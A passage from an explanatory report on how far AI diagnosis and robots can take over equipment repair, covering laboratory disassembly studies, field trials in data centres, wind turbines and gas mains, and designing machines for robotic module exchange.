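That saving comes from an economic model. The actual rates of repairs and breakdowns did not change significantly, which the researchers think may be because repairs became more expensive over the same period. If the model is right, prediction software can reduce human repair hours without automating any repairs, by identifying trucks that mechanics can leave alone.

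Lorente Anon's 2025 MIT master's-level project, *Multimodal Generative AI Chatbot for Root Cause Diagnosis in Predictive Maintenance*, reported that a chatbot reduced diagnostic time by about 30%, but this was an initial result and deserves little weight.

### Who collects the evidence?

In nearly all these tests, someone else has already collected the evidence, and the model receives a table of readings, a set of records or a list of available sensors. A technician has to decide where to look, and may notice clues that aren't in the database, such as a burning smell, a wet patch on the floor or a coupling that feels loose. A technician can also open the machine if the fault can't be identified from the outside.

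*Chat Debugging* (2026) describes this division of labour among electrical engineering students at Oklahoma State University who used a language model to find faults in circuits. The model could suggest hypotheses but not test them, so the students took the measurements. In *WIP* (2026), which follows a single student, the model relied on the student's feedback to correct its mistakes about the physical circuit.

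By a rough estimate, collecting evidence took up most of the time in the trial by Shin and colleagues. Checking one part meant taking off its cover, isolating it, measuring it and putting everything back, which took 45 to 86 seconds on average, depending on the part. Using the AI's screen added less than three seconds per check. Eight checks at this rate would take 6 to 11 minutes, which is almost all the time people spent on the task.

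An AI that pointed straight at the four faulty parts would have cut the checks from eight to four and perhaps saved nearly half the time. Somebody would still have had to do the remaining four checks and replace the parts. These parts were on a table under light covers. Opening a pump to look at a bearing takes much longer, so handling would probably take up an even larger share of diagnosis on a machine like that.

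The evidence partly supports the view that diagnosis is the easier half of repair, since reasoning from evidence already in a computer seems easier to automate than physical repair. Software does this reasoning fairly well, sometimes better than the available alternatives, and in the robot trial its diagnoses were good enough for novices to follow. Friedrich, Gulde and colleagues (2025), in *Maintenance automation*, likewise describe diagnostic software as well established, while people still make most of the corrections.

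It is much less clear that diagnosis as a whole is easier, given the physical checks it involves. More sensors would let software do some of these checks. For example, a motor with sensors for bearing temperature and the state of its fuse would need fewer checks by hand.

In a better test, experienced mechanics and AI-guided novices would repair the same worn machines, with faults that nobody had planted. Researchers would record how many hours each group spent thinking and how many handling the machines, which working parts they replaced, and whether the machines were still running a month later.

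## Laboratory tests of robots at disassembly and repair

Repair still requires physical work after a fault has been correctly diagnosed. Roboticists have tested robots at removing parts and at fitting them, but rarely both in the same experiment. Disassembly research is mostly aimed at recycling, while robots in assembly research usually work with new parts.

### Why disassembly is not assembly in reverse

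The LessWrong optimist wanted robots to follow a machine's assembly plan backwards. This sometimes works, and removing a part may even be easier than inserting it, since a robot has to aim a peg carefully to fit it into a tight hole but not to pull it out. But many joints open differently from how they close. A snap-fit closes with one push because the clip bends out of the way by itself. To open it, a robot has to hold the clip back while pulling the parts apart, and old plastic may crack.

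*Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about removing a cover with two hooks along one edge and two lips along the other, which come free in stages. Nobody knows in advance how stiff a discarded product's plastic is, and the hooks may be worn or bent, so the drawings don't reliably show which way the cover will move. The robot has to work out the direction from the forces it measures while pulling.

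The robot also has to find fasteners that dirt may hide. Small error rates add up, because one remaining screw can hold a whole cover in place. *Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions* gives the example of an air conditioner with 20 screws. A system that detects each screw 95% of the time would find all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). To find all 20 on nine units out of ten, it would need to detect each screw about 99.5% of the time.

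### An early maintenance robot

*Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system* (Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that plans by itself how to exchange a broken part. This early attempt is almost a decade old, so it is not a guide to what robots can do now.

The robot starts with the design drawings, which list the parts and how they touch. It then looks at the real machine with a depth camera and keeps a probability, for each part, that the part is where the drawings put it. Each new image updates the odds:

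new odds = old odds × odds implied by the latest image

If the odds that a valve is in its place start at 1 to 1, and two images each imply an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1), the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. When the probability is above a set threshold, the robot treats the valve's position as known.

Next, the software works out which way each part can move. It treats each direction as a point on a sphere around the part. A flat face resting against another part blocks half of the sphere. Two such faces at right angles leave a quarter of it open, and three leave an eighth. The software samples points across the sphere and keeps those that no contact blocks. Planning takes only about 0.05 seconds per action because the software doesn't simulate collisions.

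The robot has four kinds of action (move, twist, pull and put) and picks a tool for each, such as a screwdriver to twist a screw. It plans actions only for parts it can see and reach, and orders them to reduce travel and tool changes. In simulated problems with four to six actions, the best order was about 21% faster than always doing the nearest action next. The software plans the arm's path in long steps through open space and short ones near obstacles.

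Finally, the software turns each action into movements. To remove a screw, the arm fetches the screwdriver, moves roughly into position, lines up using the camera, turns the screw while controlling the force, and puts the screw down in a known place. The robot refits the parts by running its disassembly plan backwards. This works here because the robot has just taken the machine apart and put every part in a known place.

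Friedrich and colleagues later tested the complete system on four jobs, with five attempts at each:

| Job | Successes | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a peg into a hole | 4 of 5 | 4 min 31 s |
| Fit a panel with two screws | 4 of 5 | 7 min 47 s |
| Open a screwed cover to change the lubricant | 5 of 5 | 8 min 26 s |
| Exchange a valve | 4 of 5 | 9 min 4 s |

The robot failed three times, each time while fitting parts rather than removing them. Once, a noisy force sensor made it stop too early with the peg, and twice the screwdriver failed to pick up a stored screw. None of the failures came from the planning. Three failures are too few to prove that fitting was harder than removal, but the results do suggest that removal is manageable when nothing is worn. The researchers left for future work the question of what to do when wear or corrosion stops a part from coming out.

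*A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* describes a 2026 repair cell that Friedrich also worked on. If the screwdriver slips on a damaged screw, the software can switch to milling the screw out. If a lever pushes too hard on a clip, the robot stops and tries again from a new position. A camera inspects circuit boards for charred areas and damaged components, so that the robot can expose one faulty capacitor and leave working modules assembled. The team has demonstrated screw removal and cover opening but has not yet published success rates.

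### Used air conditioners, batteries and computers

*Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions* describes the most realistic of the recent tests, which used 120 outdoor air-conditioner units from a Japanese recycling plant. Two robot arms had to remove the screws and covers. They opened 72 units and failed on 20. The researchers excluded the other 28 because their screws had seized badly, mud or spider webs hid the screw slots, or the covers were too bent.

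The reported success rate is 78.3%, but counting the excluded units lowers it to 60%. The plant handles about 600 units a day, and people have to open the ones the robot can't. That would be about 130 units a day at a 78.3% success rate and 240 at 60%.

The robot took 193 seconds per unit on average, including about 80 seconds to remove the screws. Its vision system found 99.8% of the screws on a test rig. At that rate, it would miss at least one screw on only about 4% of 20-screw units. Most of the failures therefore probably came from handling rather than vision, unless the vision system did much worse on real units.

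Uncertainty about the position of parts can cause trouble even when the parts are in good condition. In *RAPID*, Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026) had a robot unscrew the top cover of a battery from a Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric car. They chose this battery partly because they could take it apart and put it back together.

| How the robot located each fastener | Removed at first attempt | Time for the cover |
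|---|---|---|
| A person had guided the arm to it beforehand | 97% | 24 min |
| From an earlier camera scan | 57% | 29 min |
| From the scan, with a camera correction close up | 83% | 36 min |
| People doing the job by hand | 100% | 17 min |

The robot did best when it repeated positions that a person had taught it, as a production robot does. Its success rate fell from 97% to 57% when it had to find the fasteners itself, even though none were rusted. The shiny cover made them harder to find by interfering with the depth camera. Allen and colleagues ran the robot well below its top speed and allowed no second attempts, so a finished system would do better. But they left missing and deteriorated screws, which would lower its performance, to future work.

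Even the robot with the 97% success rate leaves about two of the cover's 68 fasteners in place. It could still save a lot of work, because removing fasteners took 98 of the 130 person-minutes people spent dismantling the whole battery by hand.

*Vision-Guided Dual-Arm Humanoid Robotic Disassembly of End-of-Life 18650 Lithium-ion Battery Packs* (2026) cites a review of 63 publications on battery disassembly. The review concluded that full automation is difficult because designs vary and live cells are dangerous, and it recommended that people and robots share the work.

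A robot can recover from some failures if it notices them. In *UNMAKE*, Das, Neilan and Koskinopoulou (2026) built a two-armed robot that checks the result of every step with a camera and then uses a language model to choose the next step. In tests on a hard disk, a small desktop computer and a laptop, the robot completed 89.7% of the steps without help, compared with 58.1% for a fixed script.

Most of the script's failures followed from earlier ones. For example, it would try to lift a lid while a screw still held it down. Repeating a failed step rarely helped the script, which completed only 5 steps after 124 failed attempts, compared with 31 after 40 for the adaptive robot. The comparison slightly overstates the adaptive robot's advantage, because in some trials a part was already missing and the script kept trying to remove it.

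But the adaptive robot took apart the whole device without help in only 8 of 30 trials, and never did so with the laptop. People sometimes had to step in when a part slipped from the gripper or a screw fell from the screwdriver. Das and colleagues used the same three devices repeatedly, so the screws had presumably been removed many times and were unlikely to be stuck.

In all of these systems, engineers had programmed the basic movements. In *EoL3D*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which produce the arm's movements directly from camera images and a written instruction. These models are closer to the general-purpose controllers that optimists about repair have in mind. The researchers trained both on recordings of a robot removing parts such as processors, memory and fans from old desktop computers.

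Each trial covered the whole job, from approaching a part to placing it in a sorting area. With the parts mounted on open fixtures, one model failed in all 350 trials and the other succeeded in 23.7%. On complete motherboards, a separately trained version of the better model succeeded in 5 of 100 trials.

Liu and colleagues also tested planning separately. Small models trained on their data gave a workable order of steps for removing a chosen part in 98% to 100% of test questions. The questions were fairly easy, since giving the same stock answer every time scored 66%. The models also got only about half of the questions right when the question fixed the order of some steps. Even so, planning a disassembly seems much easier for these systems than carrying it out.

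Better training may close part of the gap. *PACER* (2026), another disassembly study, trained a model partly on people's corrections of its mistakes. The best of eight versions succeeded in 74 of 100 trials, with 44 of 50 on one hardware setup but only 30 of 50 on another, so the skill didn't transfer fully even between laboratory setups.

Disassembly times vary as much as the success rates. The robot in *Graph-Based Adaptive Planning for Coordinated Dual-Arm Robotic Disassembly of Electronic Devices (eGRAP)* (2026) took 21 to 22 minutes to take apart a hard drive with 24 screws, while the air-conditioner robot removed about 20 screws in 80 seconds. The air-conditioner team designed its system to handle one kind of product and to meet a production schedule.

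### Comparison with assembling new parts

Robots succeed more often in most tests with new parts. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained a controller in simulation on a single six-sided peg, and the controller then succeeded in 95.0% of attempts at eight real insertion tasks it had not practised. A robot in *Disentangled Point Diffusion for Precise Object Placement* (2026) plugged in industrial connectors with success rates of 80% to 100%. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026), a robot's success rate averaged 92.8% across five types of connector, after about an hour of demonstrations. The researchers considered this too low for industry, which needs rates close to 100%.

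The most impressive result comes from simulation. *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) trained one controller on all 20 tasks of a standard assembly test board, including meshing gears and threading nuts. The controller learned without demonstrations and succeeded 98.2% of the time, even though the parts could start in awkward positions such as upside down. A real robot would also have to deal with sensor errors and with friction that the simulation gets wrong.

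These percentages are not comparable with the ones for used goods, because an insertion is one step and an air conditioner has about 20 screws to remove. If every screw had the same independent chance of coming out and nothing else could go wrong, a 78.3% success rate per unit would mean about 98.8% per screw, or 97.5% if the excluded units are counted as failures. By the same calculation, a robot that succeeded at 95% of insertions would complete 20 in a row 36% of the time.

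The air-conditioner robot looks more reliable per step than most of the insertion robots. But unscrewing is easier than pushing a connector into a tight socket, so this isn't evidence that worn parts are easy for robots to handle.

None of these experiments tested new and worn copies of the same part on the same robot. The test by Liu and colleagues came closest, with the same type of arm doing worse on complete motherboards than on open fixtures. But none of those parts were new, and the motherboard model was trained on fewer demonstrations (716, compared with 1,092). To measure the effect of wear, researchers could run the same robot and software on 50 new pumps and 50 corroded ones of the same model. So far, the evidence that wear makes parts harder for robots to handle comes mainly from researchers' descriptions of failures, such as seized screws and bent covers, and not from a measured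 difference.

### Cables, unbraced force and work by touch

Binder is fairly optimistic that robots could do most repair work, but is least certain that they could move flexible things such as cables, push hard without anything to brace against, or work by touch where they can't see.

A cable changes shape as the robot moves it, so the robot can't predict the cable's position from a drawing. Binder reports that machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness. Laboratory robots are only beginning to route single wires into clamps. Repair often involves simpler tasks. During the valve exchange by Friedrich and colleagues, the robot had to detach an air hose, and it completed the job in four of five attempts. A hose with a known connection point is much easier to handle than a loose bundle of cables in front of the part that needs replacing.

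How hard an unbraced robot can push depends mostly on its balance. Suppose a 70 kg robot stands upright and pushes on a wrench one metre above the floor, with its weight acting 15 cm in front of its heels. It starts to tip backwards when the push exceeds 70 × 9.8 × 0.15, or about 100 newtons. On a 40 cm wrench, that gives a torque of about 40 newton-metres. A bolt that needs 100 newton-metres would tip the robot over unless it leaned into the push or held on to something. Binder notes that a braced person can push about three times as hard as one standing free, which would be enough here, and suggests that a robot could clamp itself in place.

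None of the experiments above measured this. The arms that unscrewed the batteries, air conditioners and hard disks all worked from fixed mounts. The air-conditioner robot had an impact driver to loosen stuck screws and a magnetic table to hold the unit still. The researchers still excluded the units with the worst seized screws. A free-standing robot would presumably do worse.

The closest result for work by touch comes from *From Reach to Insert* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot used touch sensors to push parts into holes of five shapes. It succeeded 67% of the time with a gap of 0.05 mm, and the method reduced the largest contact force by 60%. The study shows that touch can guide a precise insertion, but it does not show that the robot could do the whole job without seeing, as a mechanic does when reaching behind a panel to undo a connector.

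Binder also points out that people with numbed fingertips can still hold a full glass without spilling it, so robots may not need a sense of touch as good as ours. The argument is good for ordinary handling, where people with numb fingers can watch their hands, but weaker for repairs where a mechanic has to reach behind a panel and can't see what their hands are doing.

Mechanical design can sometimes substitute for a sense of touch. Allen and colleagues found that their robot removed 97% of the battery fasteners with a six-inch extension on its tool, but only 47% with a shorter one. The longer extension had more play, so its tip moved around until it dropped onto the fastener.

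### Robots under remote control

Researchers often show what a robot can do by teleoperation, in which a person controls it from a distance. If a person can use a robot to remove a processor remotely, the arm is strong enough, the gripper can hold the part, and the joints can reach it. The robot's software may still be unable to do the job, because the person supplied the perception, judgement and corrections.

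The desktop-computer experiment allows an unusually direct comparison between human and software control of the same kind of robot arm and gripper. Operators using two joysticks drove the robot through 1,808 recorded removals, while the trained software mostly failed, so the arm and gripper were clearly not the main obstacle. Some of the gap may come from the sensors, though, because the software saw only images of 256 by 256 pixels and the operators may have had a better view. Liu and colleagues also don't report how often the operators failed, so the recordings show that the hardware can do these jobs but not how reliably.

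A failure under remote control is harder to interpret, because the robot's hand may be too clumsy or the operator may have had a poor camera angle and no sense of how hard the gripper was squeezing. Binder therefore treats teleoperated demonstrations as showing the minimum that robot bodies can do. Most of the demonstrations Binder cites involve light work such as folding laundry, so they are little evidence of whether a robot could free a seized bolt.

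If existing robots' hardware is already good enough for a repair, a software update could let them do it autonomously. Until then, remote control needs about as many operators as robots. If a job takes twice as long by joystick as by hand, a one-hour manual repair takes two hours of human labour, minus the time the operator saves by not travelling to the machine.

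## Robots at work on equipment built for people

Several companies already use or test robots to repair equipment in service that, unlike some nuclear, undersea and orbital hardware, was designed for people to fix. The robots swap cables in data centres, resurface wind-turbine blades and seal joints in gas mains. In most of these jobs a person still steers the robot or watches it work, so the robot saves labour only if it makes the fault much easier to reach or if one person can look after several robots.

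### Meta's data centres

TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises an August 2026 report by the magazine WIRED on Meta's trials of repair robots. WIRED based its report on interviews with current and former workers. Two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics have been working on network cables at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on again. At the Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components by pulling them out of their sockets and pushing them back in. A much simpler device presses the power button on a Mac mini.

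The robots are slower than technicians, and people supervise them. Engineers call this arrangement supervised autonomy: the robot acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed. Whether it saves any labour depends on how many robots one person can watch:

human time per job = robot's time per job ÷ robots per supervisor

Suppose a technician swaps a cable in 5 minutes and a robot takes 15. A person supervising one robot spends three times as long on each swap as they would by hand. With three robots per supervisor, each swap takes 5 minutes of human time, the same as by hand, and with ten it takes 1.5 minutes. Meta declined to comment on the trials, according to the technology site tbreak, so outsiders can't calculate this for the real robots.

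One Meta worker told WIRED that a cable-swapping robot that worked well could eventually eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* misreported this as 80% of technicians. The figure is one person's guess about a system Meta doesn't yet have, but if it is roughly right, a robot with a single skill could do most of the work in some jobs.

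Meta already uses wheeled robots to track inventory and is testing their use in spotting failures, but TechRepublic reports that they struggle with corners and cables, and that their greyscale cameras can't distinguish a green indicator light from a red one. The robots also create work, because people have to open doors for some of them and guide them between buildings. Workers complain about the time the robots spend recharging.

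Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require. These AI servers are among the equipment Meta most needs to keep running. Helen Oleynikova, the chief executive of Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

Meta's spokesperson, Francis Brennan, replied that the country had a major shortage of skilled workers and that "we need more workers, not fewer". Meta has started programmes meant to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Brennan's reply and the worker's estimate could both be true, because a company building data centres quickly could automate most of its cable swaps and still be short of electricians.

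None of the machines in these trials is described as a humanoid. The Russian-language ServerNews reported in June that Hyperscale Data, a US company, intended to put humanoid robots into its own data centre in Michigan (*Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД*, 2026). Its subsidiary Omnipresent Robotics was due to start making the first 30 that summer or autumn. This plan is not yet evidence that a humanoid can repair anything there.

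### Reseating and cleaning network connections

Microsoft's researchers have published more than Meta's about how a data-centre repair works. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes their prototype robots for optical network links. A plug-in unit called a transceiver at each end of the link converts electrical signals into light and back.

When a link fails, or "flaps" between working and not working, software notices and creates a repair ticket with the location. A technician usually deals with it within days, or within hours if it is urgent, and follows a fixed order:

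1. Reseat the transceiver.
2. If the same link causes another ticket soon afterwards, clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre.
3. If that fails, replace the transceiver and eventually the cable.
4. As a last resort, replace the network card or switch.

This procedure needs very little diagnosis. Reseating may clear a corroded contact, and it also restarts the transceiver, so nobody has to know which one caused the fault. Each fix is also a test, and the easiest come first, as they did for the stopped motor in the section on diagnosis. Software can check the result by detecting whether the link fails again, though an intermittent fault may still take several visits.

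One of Microsoft's prototype robots pushes a slim gripper between the cables, moves them gently apart and pulls out the transceiver. Another detaches the fibre, inspects it, cleans whatever is dirty and puts the connection back together. It inspects a cable end with eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The two robots together take a few minutes for the whole job. If the cleaning robot can't confirm that the parts are clean, it calls for a human.

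Replacing a cable usually requires laying new fibre, which Hong and colleagues did not attempt. Microsoft Research has since added fibre installation to its description of what the robots do.

The researchers adapted a scale used for self-driving cars. At Level 0 technicians do everything, and at Level 4 robots do every repair without supervision. The researchers were working on robots between Level 2 (specialised tasks under supervision or remote control) and Level 3 (whole tasks with limited supervision), and they expected the higher levels to be easier to reach once Level 2 worked. That seems optimistic, because the faults left for Level 4 would be the ones that reseating and cleaning had failed to fix.

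Much of the trouble came from the variety of transceiver designs. A large cloud company uses tens of them. Their electrical contacts follow a standard, but the end that a person grips differs in shape, material and stiffness. A robot therefore has to handle each design differently, even though the parts are nearly interchangeable to a network engineer.

Crowded cables were the other large problem. Touching one during a repair can disturb its neighbours and cause new faults. Hong and colleagues suggest that a robot could report in advance which cables it will touch, so that software could move traffic off them first.

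One argument against using humanoid robots in data centres is that even skilled people find it hard to lift heavy equipment out of the top of a tall rack, and their fingers are often too big to get between the cables. A small gripper made for the task does better. The argument applies to data centres as they are now, where there are only a few kinds of job and each is done often enough to justify special tools. It may not apply to a factory with hundreds of different machines.

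### Wind-turbine blades

Rain and dust wear away the front edge of a wind-turbine blade. To repair it, technicians on ropes or platforms grind off the damaged surface, rebuild the profile with filler and apply a protective coating. The Latvian company Aerones makes a robot that a winch lifts to the blade, where it does the same steps.

The energy company ENGIE tried the robot on a turbine with 55-metre blades at Bétheniville, France. According to ENGIE's *Innovation in wind power*, the repair took 30 to 35 hours and cost an estimated €13,000 per turbine. A conventional repair of one blade of that length with average erosion takes 5 to 9 days, depending on the method and the wind.

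It is unclear whether ENGIE's 30 to 35 hours cover one blade or all three. If they cover one, and a conventional working day lasts ten hours, the robot cut the time by 30% to 67%. If they cover all three, the saving is much larger.

Aerones' own account, *Vestas France & TotalEnergies* (2026), describes the repair of 36 blades on 12 turbines at Dainville, at an average of 4 hours 40 minutes per blade, or 14 hours per turbine. That is less than half of ENGIE's figure, even on the reading that favours the robot. Both accounts could be accurate, since the blades at Dainville may have been less worn, but a wind-farm owner would be wise to plan with ENGIE's figure.

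Aerones claims its repairs are "over 30% faster" than traditional methods, and reports completing more than 1.3 blades a day against an industry benchmark of one. If the claim rests on that comparison, it is slightly wrong, because completing 30% more blades a day means spending about 23% less time on each. A comparison with a rope crew working on the same turbines would also be stronger evidence than a comparison with a benchmark.

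Installing the robot took 90 minutes and removing it took 60, so more than half of the 280 minutes went on getting it to the blade and back. Applying the coating took five minutes, so a robot that did this faster would barely change the total.

According to ENGIE, a person operates the robot throughout. The Government of Japan (2025) reports that an operator on the ground also controls the robot made by a Japanese rival, LEBO Robotics, and that this robot halves polishing time and cuts painting time by two-thirds compared with manual work. LEBO expects to offer fully autonomous robots within a few years.

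Energy Cluster Denmark's *Intelligent robot reduces wind turbine blade repair costs by up to 66%* describes a robot that already repairs blades autonomously. The 66% saving is a best case, and the robot's maker, Rope Robotics, took part in the project.

All of these robots treat worn surfaces rather than deeper damage. Wind companies grade erosion from 1 to 5, and none of the blades at Dainville was above category 3. In the trade magazine PES, Aerones explains that a robot can repair category 3 damage in a planned sequence because the load-bearing layers are usually sound. In category 4, the damage reaches the material underneath, often over several metres, and in category 5, someone has to judge whether the blade is worth saving.

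ENGIE North America's *Robots Take on Wind Turbine Blade Erosion* (2026) likewise recommends the robots for routine erosion but not for severe structural damage. Technicians still do the vast majority of structural repairs by hand, according to *A robotic system revolutionises the repair of wind blades*, from the Spanish research centre Tecnalia. However, Tecnalia and its partners have tested a robot that applies repair patches.

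This is perhaps the best field evidence that a machine's condition matters. The blade and the robot stay the same, but the robot stops being useful as the wear gets worse. An owner could send the robot earlier and more often so that fewer blades reach category 4. Frequent robotic servicing would then replace some human repair, even though the robot still couldn't do the difficult job.

### Joints in live gas mains

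Old cast-iron gas mains leak at the joints between pipes. Scotia Gas Networks (SGN), a British gas distributor, told its regulator that the usual repair method required a separate hole in the road for every joint. CISBOT, a robot from the US company ULC, enters the main through one hole, travels along the pipe while the gas is still flowing, and injects sealant into each joint it reaches.

Cadent, another British distributor, used the robot on 5 km of mains in the London borough of Kensington and Chelsea. It sealed 1,300 joints from 20 holes in seven months, an average of 65 joints per hole. Cadent estimates that the work would otherwise have taken about three years. On a job in Greenwich, the robot travelled 493 metres from one hole and found 136 joints to treat, according to SGN's *A double UK first for our engineers*.

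The robot isn't especially quick at sealing joints. It averaged about 43 a week in Kensington and Chelsea. On Oxford Street it sealed 357 in 12 weeks, or about 30 a week, according to Cadent's *Using robotic technology to upgrade gas pipes*. Most of the time saved presumably comes from not having to dig 1,280 holes.

Even so, many people are involved. In New York, the utility Con Edison chooses which mains to repair, ABC7 New York reported. Con Edison digs the hole and installs the entry fitting, while ULC operates and maintains the robot, according to Con Edison slides published by the US environmental regulator (EPA, 2017). At Cadent's site, trained operators steered the robot from a vehicle above the pipe. At a job in Boston that The Robot Report visited, there were trucks from both ULC and the gas company, and a police detail.

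Cadent's figures measure calendar time, which may fall faster than labour, and labour is what matters when repairers are scarce. Suppose the old method needed six people for three years (18 person-years) and the robot needed twelve people for seven months (7 person-years). The job would finish 81% sooner but use only 61% less labour.

Nobody has to work out which joint is leaking. ULC's president, Gregory Penza, told ABC7 New York that the company seals all the joints so that leaks don't come back. Once the robot is inside the pipe, sealing a sound joint is probably cheaper than deciding whether to skip it.

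The Construction Index, a trade news site, reported that CISBOT had repaired 50,000 joints in 14 years, 33,000 of them in Britain. This is by far the longest record of any robot in this section, and it shows that a repair robot can be useful for many years without being autonomous.

### Walking robots and drones

Inspection robots have an easier job because they mostly look at equipment without touching it. Data centres have started using Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, for patrols. Fortune (2026) reports that such robots can find their own way around complicated sites, film continuously and alert people to security threats. Boston Dynamics says interest from data centres has risen enormously, but the company is describing demand for its own product. The ability to detect intruders also doesn't show that a robot can detect mechanical faults, such as a worn bearing.

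Each wind turbine blade contains a conductor that carries lightning safely to the ground, and ENGIE has to test it every five years. A drone can do this by flying up to the blade, connecting a cable and measuring the electrical resistance. ENGIE reports that the drone can test eight or more turbines a day, compared with about two for technicians on ropes. Technicians then re-check only the blades that the drone has flagged.

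For a hypothetical wind farm with 100 turbines, the rope crew would need 50 days to inspect them all. The drone would need 12.5 days, and if it flagged a tenth of the turbines, the crew would spend 5 days on those. The crew's time on ropes would therefore fall by 90% without any robot doing repairs, though somebody would have to run the drone.

ENGIE was less successful inside the blades. A drone cut inspection time from about 30 minutes to 20, but the result depended heavily on the pilot's skill, and control problems limited how far into a blade it could fly. ENGIE thinks a fully automated flight could take 5 to 7 minutes.

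### Whether inspection comes before repair

The wind industry broadly fits the common claim that companies automate inspection well before repair. Drones have replaced much of the climbing for lightning tests, while people still do most structural repairs. But inspection and repair machines differ less in autonomy than this suggests. ENGIE's drone for inspecting the inside of blades needed a skilled pilot, and Aerones' repair robot needs an operator.

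In data centres, detection is much more automated than repair when the equipment monitors itself. Microsoft's software detects a failing link without a robot, but a technician usually has to walk over and fix it. Inspection by a moving robot is much less advanced, as Meta's trouble with coloured lights shows. Gas mains don't fit this pattern, because the same robot inspects and seals the joints, and the crew can treat every joint without first finding the leak.

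Inspection tends to come first, mainly because sensors are cheap and don't have to touch anything. But where a fix is cheap and harmless, a robot can apply it everywhere without inspecting first.

### Repetition and access

A second common view is that repair robots succeed when the same job recurs on many similar assets. The gas joints are the clearest example, and moderately worn blades are another. The earlier break-even calculation for rare repairs leads to the same expectation.

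But repetition isn't enough to bring robots into regular use. Data centres contain enormous numbers of cables and transceivers, and their robots are still in trials. Part of the reason is the variety that Hong and colleagues describe. Another is probably that a technician can walk up to a rack, so a robot has to compete on the handling itself. A slow robot with a full-time operator can still be the better option where people would have to dig up a road to reach a gas joint or hang from a rope to reach a wind-turbine blade.

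Poor access makes repair harder to automate when a robot has to reach past pipes and panels as a mechanic would. But when the place is dangerous or expensive for people to reach, poor access is a reason to buy the robot. The safety coordinator at TotalEnergies, which owns the Dainville turbines, also gave a legal reason, saying that French labour law requires companies to avoid rope work whenever there is an alternative.

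The established robots also don't do the hardest physical work. CISBOT adds sealant to a joint without undoing its bolts, and the blade robots grind and coat a surface. Neither takes a worn machine apart and makes it run again, as a mechanic does with a corroded pump. The laboratory success rates are still better evidence about that kind of work than anything these companies have published.

### Trials that nobody hears about

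Companies seldom publish their failures. Suppose 20 companies each test a repair robot and 5 succeed. If all 5 publish their results but only 1 of the other 15 does, readers will see that 5 of the 6 published trials succeeded, although only 5 of the 20 trials did.

The Meta trials may be a partial exception, because workers gave the details to journalists. That is probably why the details include flat batteries and closed doors, which manufacturers rarely mention in case studies. ENGIE also deserves some credit for describing what went wrong with its drone.

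The link between repetition and success could also come from how companies choose which jobs to try. If they try robots only on jobs that recur thousands of times, every success will involve such a job, even if robots would do just as well on rarer ones. A large operator could settle this by publishing a list of every repair robot it tests, including those it abandons, with the hours people spent on each job before and during the trial.

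### Who finds the fault, who decides and who acts

Speeds in the table refer to elapsed time, which is not the same as hours of labour.

| Robot | Who finds the fault | Who decides | Who acts | Speed against people | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's cable, power and reseating robots | Unknown | Unknown | Robot, under supervision | Slower | Supervision, dense cabling, moving some robots between buildings |
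| Microsoft's transceiver prototypes | Software | Software and a fixed order of fixes | Robot; a person if cleaning fails | Faster at inspecting fibre; unknown for the whole repair | Failed cleaning, and laying new fibre in the 2024 version |
| Aerones' blade robot | Inspection before the repair | Turbine owner and repair crew | Robot, with an operator | 30 to 35 hours, against 5 to 9 days per blade (ENGIE) | Installation, control, severe damage |
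| CISBOT in gas mains | Operator, using cameras; often treats every joint | Gas company | Robot, with operators | About five times faster (Cadent) | Digging, control, maintaining the robot |
| Lightning-test drone | Drone | Technicians, after a re-check | Technicians | At least four times faster, for the test only | Re-checks and all repairs |
| Spot on patrol | Robot, for security threats | People | People | Unknown | Any response to an alert |

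## Equipment designed to be repaired by robots

Engineers can also make repair easier for robots by changing the equipment, just as Grundfos changed its pump to suit its assembly robots. If a machine comes apart in the same few steps whatever the fault, repairing it becomes much more like production work.

Equipment designed for repair by robots usually relies on module replacement, which means swapping out a whole failed unit instead of repairing the faulty part in place.

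### Turning a repair into an exchange

When a bearing fails in the Goulds pump from the introduction, the mechanic has to work out which part failed, free a stuck impeller and decide which old parts to keep. If a designer instead built the motor, shaft, bearings, seal and impeller as one cartridge, a robot could fix a worn bearing, a leaking seal or a bent shaft by replacing the cartridge, without knowing which part had failed.

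Several features would make the exchange easier. Tapered guide pins on the cartridge would enter their holes before anything else touched, so a robot that could position the cartridge only to within a centimetre could still fit it much more accurately. Captive bolts, which stay attached to the cartridge when undone, would prevent the dropped screws that caused problems for the laboratory robots. Power and data connectors would join as the cartridge slid into place, leaving no loose cables to route. The designer would also add a handle that suits the robot's gripper and keep the space in front of the pump clear. Each cartridge would test itself to confirm that it worked once installed and to report any later fault.

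The robot would still have to isolate and drain the pump, but those steps are the same every time.

### Fitting one tile at JET

The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion machine in Oxfordshire, has one of the best-documented records of repair by robot. Its experiments made the inside of its doughnut-shaped vessel radioactive, so operators in a control room do the work there using MASCOT, a two-armed robot on the end of a long jointed boom. An operator moves a matching pair of arms and feels the forces on the robot's arms.

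*Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance?* (Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) uses video recordings to time the installation of 50 wall tiles in 2011. Each tile weighed about 10 kg, and the operator followed the same steps every time:

1. Carry the tile to the wall with both arms, line it up and push it into place, with a central pin guiding the last stretch.
2. Take a bolt-turning tool from its holder.
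3. Run in two locating dowels and two bolts.
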